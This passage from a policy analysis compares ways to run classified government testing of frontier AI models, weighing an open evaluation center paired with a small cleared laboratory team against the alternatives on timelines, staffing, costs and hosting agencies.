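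Liu rejects CAISI for this role because it has a small budget and staff and is not a national security agency. The first objection is only partly convincing. The center's 40 or more evaluations suggest its pace could be similar to the one Liu proposes, although most of those tests may have been simpler. The second objection is stronger for the secret part of the work than for the rest.

### An open center and a small cleared team

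A split arrangement would keep most testing in an open center and leave only the classified questions to a small cleared team at a laboratory. CAISI could be the open center. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a larger one, a new research center for the Commerce Department. The new center could pay more than the civil service, an advantage in hiring since new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers. The proposal argues that much work on AI security needs no classified information, although some staff might need clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak particular secrets.

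Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to establish. If the new center then had to clear its own staff, accredit a room and authorize a computer, those steps would add the 434 days in the example, and its first classified test would be more than two and a half years away. If it used a cleared team at a laboratory, it would not have to wait for those steps. CAISSI could start such an arrangement without the 18-month wait.

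| | Everything at a weapons laboratory | New cleared body | Open center with a laboratory team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a classified test | 5 days with a prepared computer, 69 without | 434 days at first | 5 or 69 days |
| Work for people without clearances | Unclassified preparation | Unclassified preparation | Most of the testing |
| Foreign specialists | No clearances, and some cannot enter the site | Generally no clearances | Can help if the center's hiring rules allow it |
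| What outsiders can check | Probably little | Probably little | The open tests |
| Main weakness | Competition with weapons work | Slow start | Limited communication between the teams |

With a prepared computer, the two teams could use the 30 days like this:

1. On days 1–5, the open center begins its own tests while the laboratory checks the model's files and loads them.
2. On days 6–8, both teams run the same unclassified tasks to check the laboratory's copy and its tools.
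3. On days 9–20, the laboratory asks the classified questions, while the open center continues with tests that need the internet or human participants.
4. On days 21–30, cleared experts finish grading and write a summary that the developer may read.

This schedule is tight, and a trial with human participants would probably take longer. But the schedule uses the whole period, whereas a center that sent a model to the laboratory only after a worrying result might have no time left for the secret questions.

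A cleared team of ten would cost about $2.5 million a year at the $250,000 per person assumed earlier for CAISSI. The true cost would be higher, because this figure excludes the server, and laboratory staff may cost more than $250,000 each. It would probably still be much less than Liu's estimate, partly because the open center would do most of the work. The team would rarely be idle if it tested models from four or five developers, each with several releases a year.

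The greatest difficulty, which NNSA and Anthropic also had, is that the people who know the model best cannot see the secret exchanges. The open center should therefore have two or three engineers with Q clearances who regularly work at the laboratory. They need their clearances and visiting arrangements well before a model arrives. Having more than one is safer in case a security concern keeps somebody away.

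The laboratory's managers might also move the team to weapons work when a deadline approaches. An agreement that reserved the staff, room and server for AI testing would reduce this risk, but the laboratory would want someone to pay for them even when they were not in use.

The best host for a classified test would depend on whose secrets it involves. Los Alamos or Livermore would suit tests of AI models for nuclear risks, because the Energy Department could approve almost everything itself. NSA could host most of the classified cyber tests more quickly, so the open center's cleared engineers would need approval to work there as well. No agency is now publicly assigned to test for chemical and biological weapons risks, so a laboratory team would fill that gap. The Energy Department would still need access to any secrets that belonged to the military or the intelligence agencies, but it could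 request that access before there was a model to test.
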